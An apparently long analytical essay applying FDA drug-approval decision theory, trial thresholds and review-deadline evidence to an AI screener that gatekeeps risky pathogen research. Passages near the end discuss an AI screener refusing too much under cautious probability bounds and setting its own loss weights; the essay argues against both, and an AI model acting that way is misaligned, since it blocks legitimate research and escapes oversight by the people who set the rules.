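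They needed a number for the harm from each error. They measured the harm of rejecting a drug that works by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). To calculate severity, they added a year's deaths from the disease to the years of healthy life that patients lost to disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They measured the harm of approving a useless drug by the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment, calculated in the same way, and used the result, 0.07, for every drug.

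| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| **Ischaemic heart disease** | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| **Diabetes** | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The threshold formula explains the spread. For pancreatic cancer, *B* is 0.71 and *H* is 0.07, so a regulator should reject a drug only if the chance that it doesn't work is above 91%. Most patients will soon die without a new treatment and have little to lose from a useless one. For prostate cancer, where existing treatments are good, the formula gives 42%. A uniform 2.5% is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

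The method also balances better evidence against delay. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but it exposes more patients to a drug that may not work and delays a good drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each extra patient in each half of the trial adds delay that does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting a good drug. That is why the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer.

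These results assume that, before the trial begins, a drug has a 50% chance of working. If the chance were 60%, the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer would be 51.2% instead of 27.9%. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

### Cancer drugs and heart devices

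A follow-up analyzed cancer using survival figures for late-stage patients and a 35% chance that a new drug works. The best false-approval rate was above 2.5% for all 23 cancers it covered, ranging from 9.7% for lung cancer to 47.9% for brain cancer. For late-stage prostate cancer it was 23.3%, while in two trials for early-stage prostate cancer the best rates were 1.8% and 0.9%. The original 1.2% averaged over everyone living with the disease, most of whom were in no immediate danger. A research gatekeeper that set one threshold for "virology" would make the same mistake, because the category covers both routine work on cold viruses and attempts to make bird flu spread.

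The follow-up also raised the chance that a candidate drug is ineffective from 65% to 80%. The best false-approval rate for brain cancer then fell from 48% to 19%, and the best trial size rose from 152 patients to 268. The harm from each type of error had not changed, but when more of the candidates are ineffective, a drug needs stronger trial results to reach the same probability of working. Similarly, a higher base rate of dangerous proposals does not change the threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*), but a proposal needs stronger evidence of safety to fall below it. An operator that is wrong about the base rate can therefore apply a sensible threshold and still make bad decisions.

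A lenient rule may also change what applicants submit. The follow-up warned that a false-approval rate near 50% could encourage firms to develop marginal drugs. It suggested a provisional approval that would expire unless later data confirmed the drug's benefit. Provisional approval would work for a research project only if the dangerous step came late enough for the operator to stop it.

Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, used patients' preferences instead of disease statistics to weigh the harm of wrong decisions. They asked people with heart failure to choose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits, then estimated how much death, complications, easier movement and longer life mattered to them. The best false-approval rate was 3.2%, close to the usual limit, but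 it could be below 2.5% for more risk-averse groups of patients. Asking the people affected is a reasonable way to weigh these harms, but it does not produce a single answer that they all share.

### Working out the costs behind a threshold

The same calculation can be used to infer *H*/*B* from an operator's threshold. An operator that refuses everything above a threshold *t* is acting as if *H*/*B* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. A threshold of 0.1% treats a false approval as 999 times as bad as a false rejection, while a threshold of 3% treats it as only 32 times as bad. If the operator of a pathogen screener says it is worried about pandemics but uses 3%, either its threshold or its statement is wrong. Outsiders can check this without seeing any proposals if the operator publishes a numerical threshold, but not if it uses a verbal standard such as the "non-trivial likelihood" in US policy.

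Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for the standard drug trial. They assumed a 2.5% false-approval rate, an 85% chance that a good drug passes, and even odds that the drug works. In that case

cost of rejecting a good drug / cost of approving a bad one = exp[(1.04² − 1.96²)/2] ≈ 0.25,

where 1.04 and 1.96 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 85% and 2.5%. The standard trial is thus the best one only if rejecting a good drug does a quarter of the harm of approving a bad one. With side effects at 0.07, this implies a disease of severity 0.02, which is very mild. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that current standards are too conservative for terminal illnesses that have no effective treatment.

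The implied weights of the two errors depend on how likely a drug is to work, though. If only one drug in five works, the same trial implies that the errors are equally bad. That is still far from the ratio for pancreatic cancer, where rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a bad one, but it makes the FDA look much less overcautious. As Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, regulators also weigh the burden of the disease and the alternatives, so the 2.5% rule doesn't capture everything the agency values.

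The agency has begun to allow a different approach. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from January, keeps 2.5% as the usual limit for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier evidence, it says a firm could choose a criterion for success that minimises the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or failing to approve an effective one. This is essentially what Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed. The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in June, according to Clinical Leader's newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

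In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write that the agency no longer insists on a fixed false-approval rate when a trial draws on substantial earlier evidence, and they call this a major break with the past. But Więcek had written on a blog in January that the passage on weighing losses was one generic paragraph and it was hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial around it. A commenter there said the guidance left completely open how to agree on starting probabilities and the value of outcomes. The FDA has accepted the principle of weighing wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals, but it has not published any weights.

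### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

The threshold formula requires a probability and two losses. For drugs, all three come from large bodies of data, but experts have disagreed by a factor of millions about the probability for research that might start a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby used data on laboratory accidents to estimate the risk that flu research will cause a pandemic. US records showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of flu, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of between 0.01% and 0.1% for each laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus.

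They then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and they assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. Their expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The article gives the death toll of the pandemic itself as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but its own inputs imply a lower figure of about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000.)

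Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, staff can be vaccinated, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the accident rate comes from the United States, and some other countries have weaker standards. The estimate also leaves out theft and deliberate misuse.

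The virologist Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the best-known ferret experiments, replied with a very different figure. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, he started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and concluded that the lab would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

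These estimates lead to opposite decisions. By the lower estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, a year of the research would have to save at least 2,000 lives to be worth the risk. Almost any benefit would justify the work by Fouchier's estimate, because the research would cause only one expected death every 20 years, even if a resulting pandemic killed 1.6 billion people.

Fouchier's precautions justify lowering the estimate, but not by that much. A probability this small is believable only if the reasoning behind it is almost certainly correct. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he overlooked something, and that the true risk is then 0.01% a year, the bottom of his critics' range. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. A screener that reported such tiny probabilities would have the same problem, because its chance of being wrong would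 be far larger than the number it gave.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a third estimate, from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, that is much closer to the critics' figure. Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at between 0.002% and 0.1%. This covers the whole United States, so the risk from a single laboratory would be lower. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, which doubles the total. The range is wide, but an operator could use it. A strong project might pass at the bottom of the range, but almost nothing would pass at the top.

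The benefits are uncertain too. Supporters say the ferret experiments were the only way to prove that a few mutations could make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, and that lists of such mutations help health agencies decide which wild viruses to worry about. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the lists are unreliable. The mutations from two prominent experiments did not reliably adapt even other H5N1 viruses to human cells, and nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. They also saw no sign that the experiments had changed how governments prepared. If they are right, *B* is small for this research, and the threshold should be low even on a moderate estimate of *H*.

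### Is science as a whole worth the risk?

The economist Matt Clancy applied the same kind of reasoning to all of science in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). His model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. The pause delays improvements in health and income, but it also delays the point at which new biological knowledge lets malicious people engineer worse pandemics. If delaying the improvements does more harm than delaying the danger prevents, faster science is good on balance.

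Clancy's figures for the danger came from a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated the chance of engineered pandemics. He found that the expected returns to science were strongly positive if he ignored the possibility that such a pandemic ends civilisation. Once he included that possibility, the answer depended on how much weight he gave to the distant future and on which group's forecasts he used, since the two groups disagreed widely.

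Where to set the line depends partly on how much future people count. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if only the 8 billion people now alive count. If a trillion future people count equally, the expected loss is about a million. More evidence about biology would not settle which figure to use.

Clancy's result is a reason to be suspicious of a gatekeeper that slows research in general, because the ordinary benefits of science are large. A pause would also delay vaccines and other defences, which could leave people exposed to the danger for longer. The result is less informative about individual projects. A gatekeeper can refuse some projects and approve the rest, and a small group of experiments may account for much of the danger and little of the benefit.

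### Expected value and precaution

The threshold formula minimises expected loss. This suits a gatekeeper because it makes thousands of decisions, and over that many the formula results in the fewest deaths if the estimates are right. It also gives a death for lack of a vaccine the same weight as a death in an outbreak. A gatekeeper that departs from the formula accepts more deaths of one kind than it prevents of the other, and should be able to explain why.

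The rule becomes hard to use when *H* is very large. If a dangerous project could kill all 8 billion people, and refusing a harmless one leads to 20 deaths, the threshold is one in 400 million. Nobody can test whether a screener's estimates are accurate for probabilities that small, and a tiny change in a guessed probability would reverse the decision. If future generations count as well, the threshold falls so far that the operator would have to refuse any project with an imaginable path to extinction. The argument from many decisions also fails here, because after an extinction nobody is left to benefit from the average.

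A separate objection to expected value is that it lets benefits elsewhere offset the death of someone in a distant country who never consented to the risk. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) appeals to the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. On their reading, an experiment that risks human life is acceptable only if its humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and no safer method could achieve them.

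The second of these conditions is very useful to a gatekeeper because reviewers can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the question even if they don't know the chance of a pandemic to within a factor of a million. The first condition is less useful because judging whether risks are "sufficiently offset" again requires comparing *B* with *H*. Precaution is also hard to apply when both approval and refusal carry risks. If the bird flu project might prevent a natural pandemic, refusing it risks lives too, so reviewers can't decide by following a rule against risking lives.

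The two approaches are compatible for most proposals. When a project could at worst harm a few people, an operator can use the formula with ordinary estimates. When it could start a pandemic, the operator should first require the applicant to show that no safer method would do, and then use the formula with the less favourable end of the credible range for *p* and *H*. This will stop some worthwhile research, which seems acceptable while the estimates differ so much, as long as the stricter rule applies only to the few projects that could spread harm beyond the laboratory. If an operator extended it to biology in general, the loss from false rejections would soon exceed the harm avoided.

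### Cautious probability bounds

An operator could also build caution into the estimated probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for a guardrail that would block dangerous actions by an AI system, but the idea carries over to screening research.

A system with several theories about how the world works would normally average their predictions, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high chance of harm, and use its prediction as an upper bound on the risk. If the true theory is on the system's list and starts with some weight, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that its weight will never fall below δ times its starting value. With δ at 1%, a system that discards theories only when they fall below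 a hundredth of their starting weight has at least a 99% chance of never discarding the true one. As long as the true theory remains, the highest risk predicted by any remaining theory is at least as high as the true risk.

Suppose a screener has three theories about an altered flu virus.

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The virus cannot spread between people** | 90% | 0.01% |
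| **It spreads poorly** | 9% | 0.05% |
| **It spreads easily** | 1% | 5% |

The operator would approve the project if it used the weighted average, which is about 0.06% and so under the 0.1% threshold, but would refuse it if it used the cautious bound of 5%.

The bound protects against errors in the weights. If the third theory deserved a weight of 3% instead of 1%, the average would be about 0.16% and approval would be a mistake. Few people would trust a screener to tell 1% from 3%. But the 0.1% threshold is already low because *H* is large, so the bound can count the same caution twice. If the weights are right, refusing this project means failing to save 20 lives, in expectation, to avoid losing 13.

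The bound also depends heavily on which theories count as plausible. If the screener ignored any theory with a weight under 2%, the bound would drop from 5% to 0.05% and the project would pass. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list. A screener that had never considered the way an experiment could go wrong would produce a low bound with full confidence. Today's language models don't keep an explicit list of theories with weights, so an operator could only approximate the method, perhaps by asking the model for the most dangerous plausible account of a project and how likely it is.

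A screener that used the bound to decide refusals would probably be very overcautious, since somebody can tell a plausible story of disaster about most work with pathogens. The bound looks more useful for deciding which proposals people should read. When the average is low but the bound is high, the answer depends on one uncertain theory, and an expert who knows the virus may be able to rule that theory out.

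### Who should set the two losses

A tenfold change in *H* moves the threshold about tenfold, so whoever sets *B* and *H* largely decides what research happens. Applicants should not set them, because they gain from approval and tend to believe in their own work. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake in the outcome to direct the risk assessment.

The FDA's draft guidance, which lets drug companies propose the starting probabilities for their own trials, has raised the same worry. A reader of the blog post *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* called this a conflict of interest. Gelman answered that companies already choose much of a trial's design, and that their choice is acceptable if they have to justify it and someone checks it. That is a fair answer when the regulator has data to check against, but it is weaker for a new pathogen experiment, where the applicant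 may know far more than anyone else and no trial will show whether a guess was too optimistic.

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest an advisory board that would put numbers on the losses from wrong approvals and wrong refusals. It would begin with patients' representatives and could add carers, doctors, drug company executives, regulators and policymakers. FDA officials would take the board's numbers into account but make every approval decision themselves, which should make it harder for any one group to exploit the system. Pathogen research puts far more people at risk than one group of patients, so a public body that answers to all of them should set the numbers. Scientists can tell it how many people might die, but the body should decide how many lives to risk to save others, because that is a political question.

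That body could not set *B* and *H* for each of thousands of proposals, but it could set them for a few classes of research, such as work that could harm only the laboratory's staff and work that could start an epidemic. It could publish the figures with its reasons, and the operator would then calculate a threshold for each class. Publication would also help keep decisions consistent. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications that found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and that it approved some drugs on a second review because it had reinterpreted the old evidence.

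The screener should estimate *p* and set out the evidence for it. It can also help with facts that bear on the losses, such as how many people a virus might infect, but it should not set the losses, even if its judgement is good. A screener that chose its own *H* could make almost any verdict look correct, and nobody could tell from a refusal whether it had found evidence of danger or had given more weight to a remote harm. Its values might also shift with a new prompt or model, without anyone deciding to change them. And if it judged benefits case by case, applicants would learn to promise more lives saved. If the losses are fixed in advance, applicants can dispute the probability behind a refusal with the operator, and citizens who object to where the line is can take that up with the body that drew it.

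## What delay costs and what deadlines do

Delaying a sound project is a temporary false rejection, so an operator can measure the losses from delay and refusal in the same units.

Suppose a project has a chance *q* of producing a result that saves *L* lives a year. A wait of *d* days then has an expected loss of

*q* × *L* × *d* / 365.

If research has a 5% chance of a result that saves 400 lives a year, the expected loss from a 90-day wait is 0.05 × 400 × 90/365, or about 5 lives. A year's wait loses 20, as does a refusal if another laboratory gets the same result a year later. The threshold examples use 20 for *B*.

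The formula assumes that a delay postpones all later benefits by the same amount. Gieringer made this assumption about drugs in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), calculating that a one-year delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year leads to 1,000 deaths, and called it a simplification. The assumption overstates the loss if the project could not have started anyway. For example, a review causes almost no loss if it runs while the laboratory waits for its grant. The assumption understates the loss if other projects need the result before they can begin.

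A wait can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a fairly accurate review cut the expected loss on a borderline proposal from 20 lives to 4, a gain of 16. If the review takes 90 days, the delay cancels four or five of those. A year's delay would lose 18 lives, more than the review gains, so the operator would do better to decide at once. For a typical unflagged proposal, even a perfect review could save only about one life, so a 90-day wait isn't worthwhile.

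### Projects that nobody submits

An operator can count the days applicants spend in its queue, but it has no record of the people who gave up before applying. If the applicant in the example drops the project and nobody else gets the result for ten years, the expected loss is 200 lives. If the prospect of a 90-day wait deters one such applicant in 40, the hidden loss is as large as the loss from making all 40 wait.

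Paperwork can deter people too. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the drug company Parke-Davis needed 27 pages to introduce a product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages to apply for approval of an anaesthetic in 1968. Gieringer describes growing evidence of "orphan drugs", potentially useful medicines that firms did not bring to the US market because approval would have cost more than the drugs could earn.

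Carpenter and Ting model this behaviour mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. A firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. The firm can submit the product, run another test or abandon it, depending on what it expects the regulator to do. In this model, the regulator can discourage firms from submitting the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard.

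Making submission more expensive has mixed effects in the model. A firm that pays a lot to apply probably believes in its product, so the regulator approves more readily and more bad products get through. A research gatekeeper should be especially wary of this kind of deterrent, because a long wait discourages applicants who are short of money or time, and there is little reason to think their projects are the dangerous ones.

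Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions about false approvals against FDA data and found support for them. They did not test their predictions about false rejections, which are much harder to observe.

### The 1962 drug amendments

The 1962 amendments to US drug law greatly changed how long new drugs had to wait for the FDA. Under the 1938 law, a firm could begin selling a new drug unless the agency rejected the application within 60 days. The amendments ended this default approval and added a test of effectiveness.

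Approvals of innovative drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year between 1965 and 1970. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had done more harm than good. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that they saved consumers about $100 million a year by reducing spending on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through a smaller supply of drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

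Peltzman inferred the benefit from sales. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned how well it worked. Demand after four years was about the same as at the start, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs. But steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works, because a doctor who sees a few dozen patients, without a controlled experiment, may never learn that it does nothing.

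The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline in his model, and answered that the FDA's judgement of which drugs were important was highly subjective. The agency also claimed that Americans were not missing any valuable drug whose safety and effectiveness had been adequately shown. That claim was nearly circular, because the FDA decided what counted as adequate. A year later, its drugs director modified the claim and acknowledged that some drugs available only abroad offered potential gains.

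Other economists challenged Peltzman's method, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). Gieringer thought the most important problem was that Peltzman blamed regulation for the whole slowdown. Other countries had a similar decline, and drug companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. A later study by the economist Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, still found that regulation had reduced the introduction of new drugs by 60%. The amendments probably deprived patients of some good drugs, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many, or for the harm that the same rules prevented.

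*Peltzman Revisited*, written after the pandemic, found that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. In the delay formula, *L* was enormous, so even a few weeks mattered. The paper also argues that a full analysis should count the unproven treatments people use while they wait for approved ones. Scientists facing a long queue might similarly move their work to a place without a gatekeeper.

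### The beta-blocker estimate

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He concluded that Britain had gained by getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm from side effects. He estimated that the late introduction of alprenolol, a beta blocker for high blood pressure and angina, led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year, which would mean about 2,500 for every 90 days of delay.

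Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but say that Wardell and his co-author had no rigorous statistical method. They know of no replication that has confirmed or refuted the claim. The journalist Philip Hilts later estimated fewer deaths and put less of the blame on the FDA, but Carpenter and Ting find his evidence thin as well.

A better estimate would have to subtract the benefit patients could already get from existing drugs. By the time of the 1973 hearings, American doctors had another beta blocker, propranolol, although some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate it. The estimate would also have to subtract the harm from drugs that turned out badly. Peltzman had told the senators that Americans lacked practolol, which later caused serious side effects in British patients.

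Some of the delay had little to do with the legal standard. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. It then reorganised, and by 1974 Wardell told the Senate that it had improved markedly. A research gatekeeper could have a similar bottleneck if every project of a certain kind needed the same expert's approval.

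### Faster reviews under the 1992 user fee act

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA had to complete 90% of its reviews within a deadline or risk losing the money. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. The fees may also give drug companies influence over the agency.

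*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) examined 662 drugs that firms submitted between 1979 and 2002. The average approval time fell from 28.2 months in the years just before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to 18.6 months in the act's first five years and 16.1 in the next five. Approval times had already been falling by about 2% a year, so the paper estimated how long each drug would have taken if that trend had continued and counted only the additional reduction as the act's effect.

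They then used sales figures to estimate that this speed was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. For the harm, they attributed to the act all the harm from drugs that were approved under it and later withdrawn for safety, and assumed that those drugs had done no good. Even so, the loss came to at most 56,000 life-years.

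The comparison is closer than it looks. Philipson and colleagues also considered a value of $300,000 per life-year, at which the same gain converts to only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, and the top of that range is close to the lowest estimate of the gain. The "life-years gained" were also converted from dollars rather than based on a count of patients who lived longer because of faster approval.

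Philipson and colleagues found no significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn, which was 2% to 3% both before and after the act. But withdrawals are so rare that their data could easily have missed a real increase. The share also doesn't show how many people each withdrawn drug harmed.

### How one drug can reverse the result

Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In the 2008 journal version of their study, Philipson and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had killed 1,349 people. They based the figure on reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases.

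A 2024 recalculation replaced that figure with one based on medical records. The FDA epidemiologist David Graham and others had compared California patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers, then scaled the difference up to all American prescriptions.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart attacks caused by Vioxx** | 88,000 | 140,000 |
| **Deaths, if 44% were fatal** | 38,720 | 61,600 |
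| **Life-years lost, at 16.2 per death** | 627,264 | 997,920 |

Even the low estimate is twice the largest gain that Philipson and colleagues found for the whole act. In dollar terms, the recalculation put the harm from Vioxx at $32 billion to $232 billion, which turned the act's net effect into a loss of $1 billion to $201 billion.

One drug could do this because its harm was large compared with the average gain from approving a drug faster. Philipson and colleagues had sales data for 284 drugs, so their estimate works out at about 600 to 1,100 life-years gained per drug. At that rate, offsetting the harm from Vioxx would take faster approval of roughly 600 to 1,600 drugs, far more than the act had covered.

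The recalculation attributes all of this harm to the act, which is probably too much. Vioxx might well have passed a slower review, since the trial that ended its sale came five years after approval. If a slower review would only have delayed Vioxx by a year, about a fifth of the deaths, or 125,000 to 200,000 lost life-years, would be attributable to the act. The act might then still have done more good than harm. An FDA official also objected that Graham's estimate of the deaths came from a mathematical model built on assumptions. Vioxx makes the earlier favourable result much less secure, but it does not prove that faster review was a mistake.

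This makes it very hard to judge a research gatekeeper by its record. Suppose that skipping a 90-day review saves 5 lives per project, and that a laboratory pandemic would kill 17 million people, near the low end of the range considered earlier. Skipping the review is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 3.4 million chance of a pandemic per project. Ten thousand fast approvals without a disaster could rule out only an added risk above about 3 in 10,000 per project, which is about 1,000 times that threshold.

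An operator therefore can't use a clean record to justify faster review of projects that might start an epidemic. It needs evidence about the project itself, such as whether an altered virus can spread between people. For research that could at worst harm a few people, the record builds up quickly enough to be useful, so the operator can shorten reviews and monitor the results.

### Approvals just before a deadline

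The user fee act also shows how deadlines affect the people who have to meet them. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched up in the two months before the FDA's deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large. The FDA approved Vioxx close to its deadline.

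The FDA disputed the finding on the day it came out. CTV News reported that the agency's own figures also showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one it doubted. Carpenter and his co-authors rechecked their statistics and stood by the result.

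Woodcock's point shows that nothing forces reviewers to approve a doubtful drug, but not that they are equally careful when time is short. A stronger objection is that easy drugs are approved early, and the difficult ones left until the deadline might be riskier however long the FDA spent on them. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which were probably just as difficult, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

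Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first showed that the deadline had changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. For priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and no such peak had existed before the act. When Congress moved the deadline for other drugs from 12 months to ten, the peak moved too, which is hard to explain by how difficult the drugs were to review.

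They then followed 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.3 times as high. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated and whether it had priority. The results were similar when they compared these drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the act. Withdrawals were few, and the reported standard error implies an interval from about 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal figure.

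The cause may lie in the last steps of a review. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about risks and safe use. Drugs reviewed under a deadline were also less likely to go before the agency's outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether these changes led to the safety problems, and they say the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

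Reviewers also rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6% of their approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these rushes led to more reports of serious side effects than other drugs. They were no more novel, and companies did not seem to be timing their applications to benefit from the rushes.

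Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, though they did not measure the lives saved by approving good drugs sooner. If regulators are usually too strict, laxer review in December might even help, but a regulator that wanted a more lenient standard would have no reason to apply it only at the end of the year.

Cohen and colleagues also cite two papers, one from 2017, that challenge the finding about formal deadlines. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of approvals is strong. Deadlines probably also make some approvals less safe, but estimates of this effect are too uncertain to use in a calculation.

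### Where the queue goes when software reads

A language model can read a proposal in minutes, so its work should not pile up before a deadline, although an operator can still rush it by allowing less computing time for each proposal. At the FDA, deadlines seem to do the most harm to consulting outside experts and setting the conditions of use, and people would still do most of that work. For the bird flu project, someone would still have to ask a virologist about the mutations and decide what containment to require.

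The queue therefore moves to the people who review the screener's flags. In the earlier example, 100,000 proposals a year produced 5,090 flags, which six reviewers could just about handle. If one of them leaves, about 850 flags go unread in the first year. A proposal flagged at the end of that year waits ten weeks, and one flagged a year later waits about 20.

Small changes elsewhere have the same effect. If the screener wrongly flags 6% of harmless proposals instead of 5%, the six reviewers get about 1,000 extra flags and fall ten weeks behind in a year. The same happens if applicants submit a fifth more proposals, which is quite possible if fast answers encourage people to apply. Reducing false alarms would shorten this queue, but making the software read faster would not.

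There seems to be no published measurement of how such queues behave, so the FDA's experience is the best guide available. Suppose the operator sets a target of 90 days, which is also the review target for pathogen research. A ten-week queue would leave less than three weeks for the review. Reviewers would then rush the decisions where mistakes matter most, because flagged proposals are much more likely than others to be dangerous. They could finish fastest by accepting the screener's recommendation without much thought, in which case the human review would add little except delay.

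Reviewers can also meet a deadline without helping the applicant. The FDA can meet its deadline by sending a company a list of deficiencies, and the company may then need many more months to win approval. A research gatekeeper could do the same by asking for more information on day 89. The operator should therefore measure the time from first submission to final decision, as well as the time to its first reply.

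Reviewers should also limit losses from delay by starting with the projects where delay does the most harm per hour of review needed. If delaying a project loses 20 lives a year and its review takes two hours, it should go ahead of one where delay loses 40 lives a year and review takes ten hours. The operator could keep applicants from exaggerating their projects' benefits by setting priorities for broad classes of research, much as the FDA separates priority drugs from the rest.

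An operator can check for rushing by plotting approvals against days left before the deadline. If approvals cluster just before the deadline, the operator can borrow either of two remedies that Cohen and colleagues propose for drugs. One is to require a steadier flow of decisions through the year. The other is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a rush get a second review before the final go-ahead. For research, the second review would have to come before the dangerous step.

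The operator also has to decide what happens if a review misses its deadline. Before 1962, a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time. A rule like that would be reasonable for projects that could do little harm, because it stops a slow office from blocking them indefinitely, but it would be reckless for a flagged project that could start an epidemic. If the deadline passes for a project that dangerous, the file should go to a more senior reviewer, and the experiment should wait until someone decides.

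## Why gatekeepers lean toward refusal

A senior official deciding on a flagged project usually has more to lose by approving it than by refusing it. Critics of the FDA have argued for decades that this makes gatekeepers overcautious, even when their staff are competent and mean well.

When a gatekeeper approves something dangerous, journalists can often name the victims and trace their injuries to the approval. The harm from refusing something valuable is harder to see, because people die of a disease they would have had anyway and nobody knows which of them the project would have saved. Press reports, lawsuits and official inquiries therefore follow false approvals much more often than false rejections. A reviewer who wants to keep their job and reputation will notice this and tend to give the harm from refusing too little weight.

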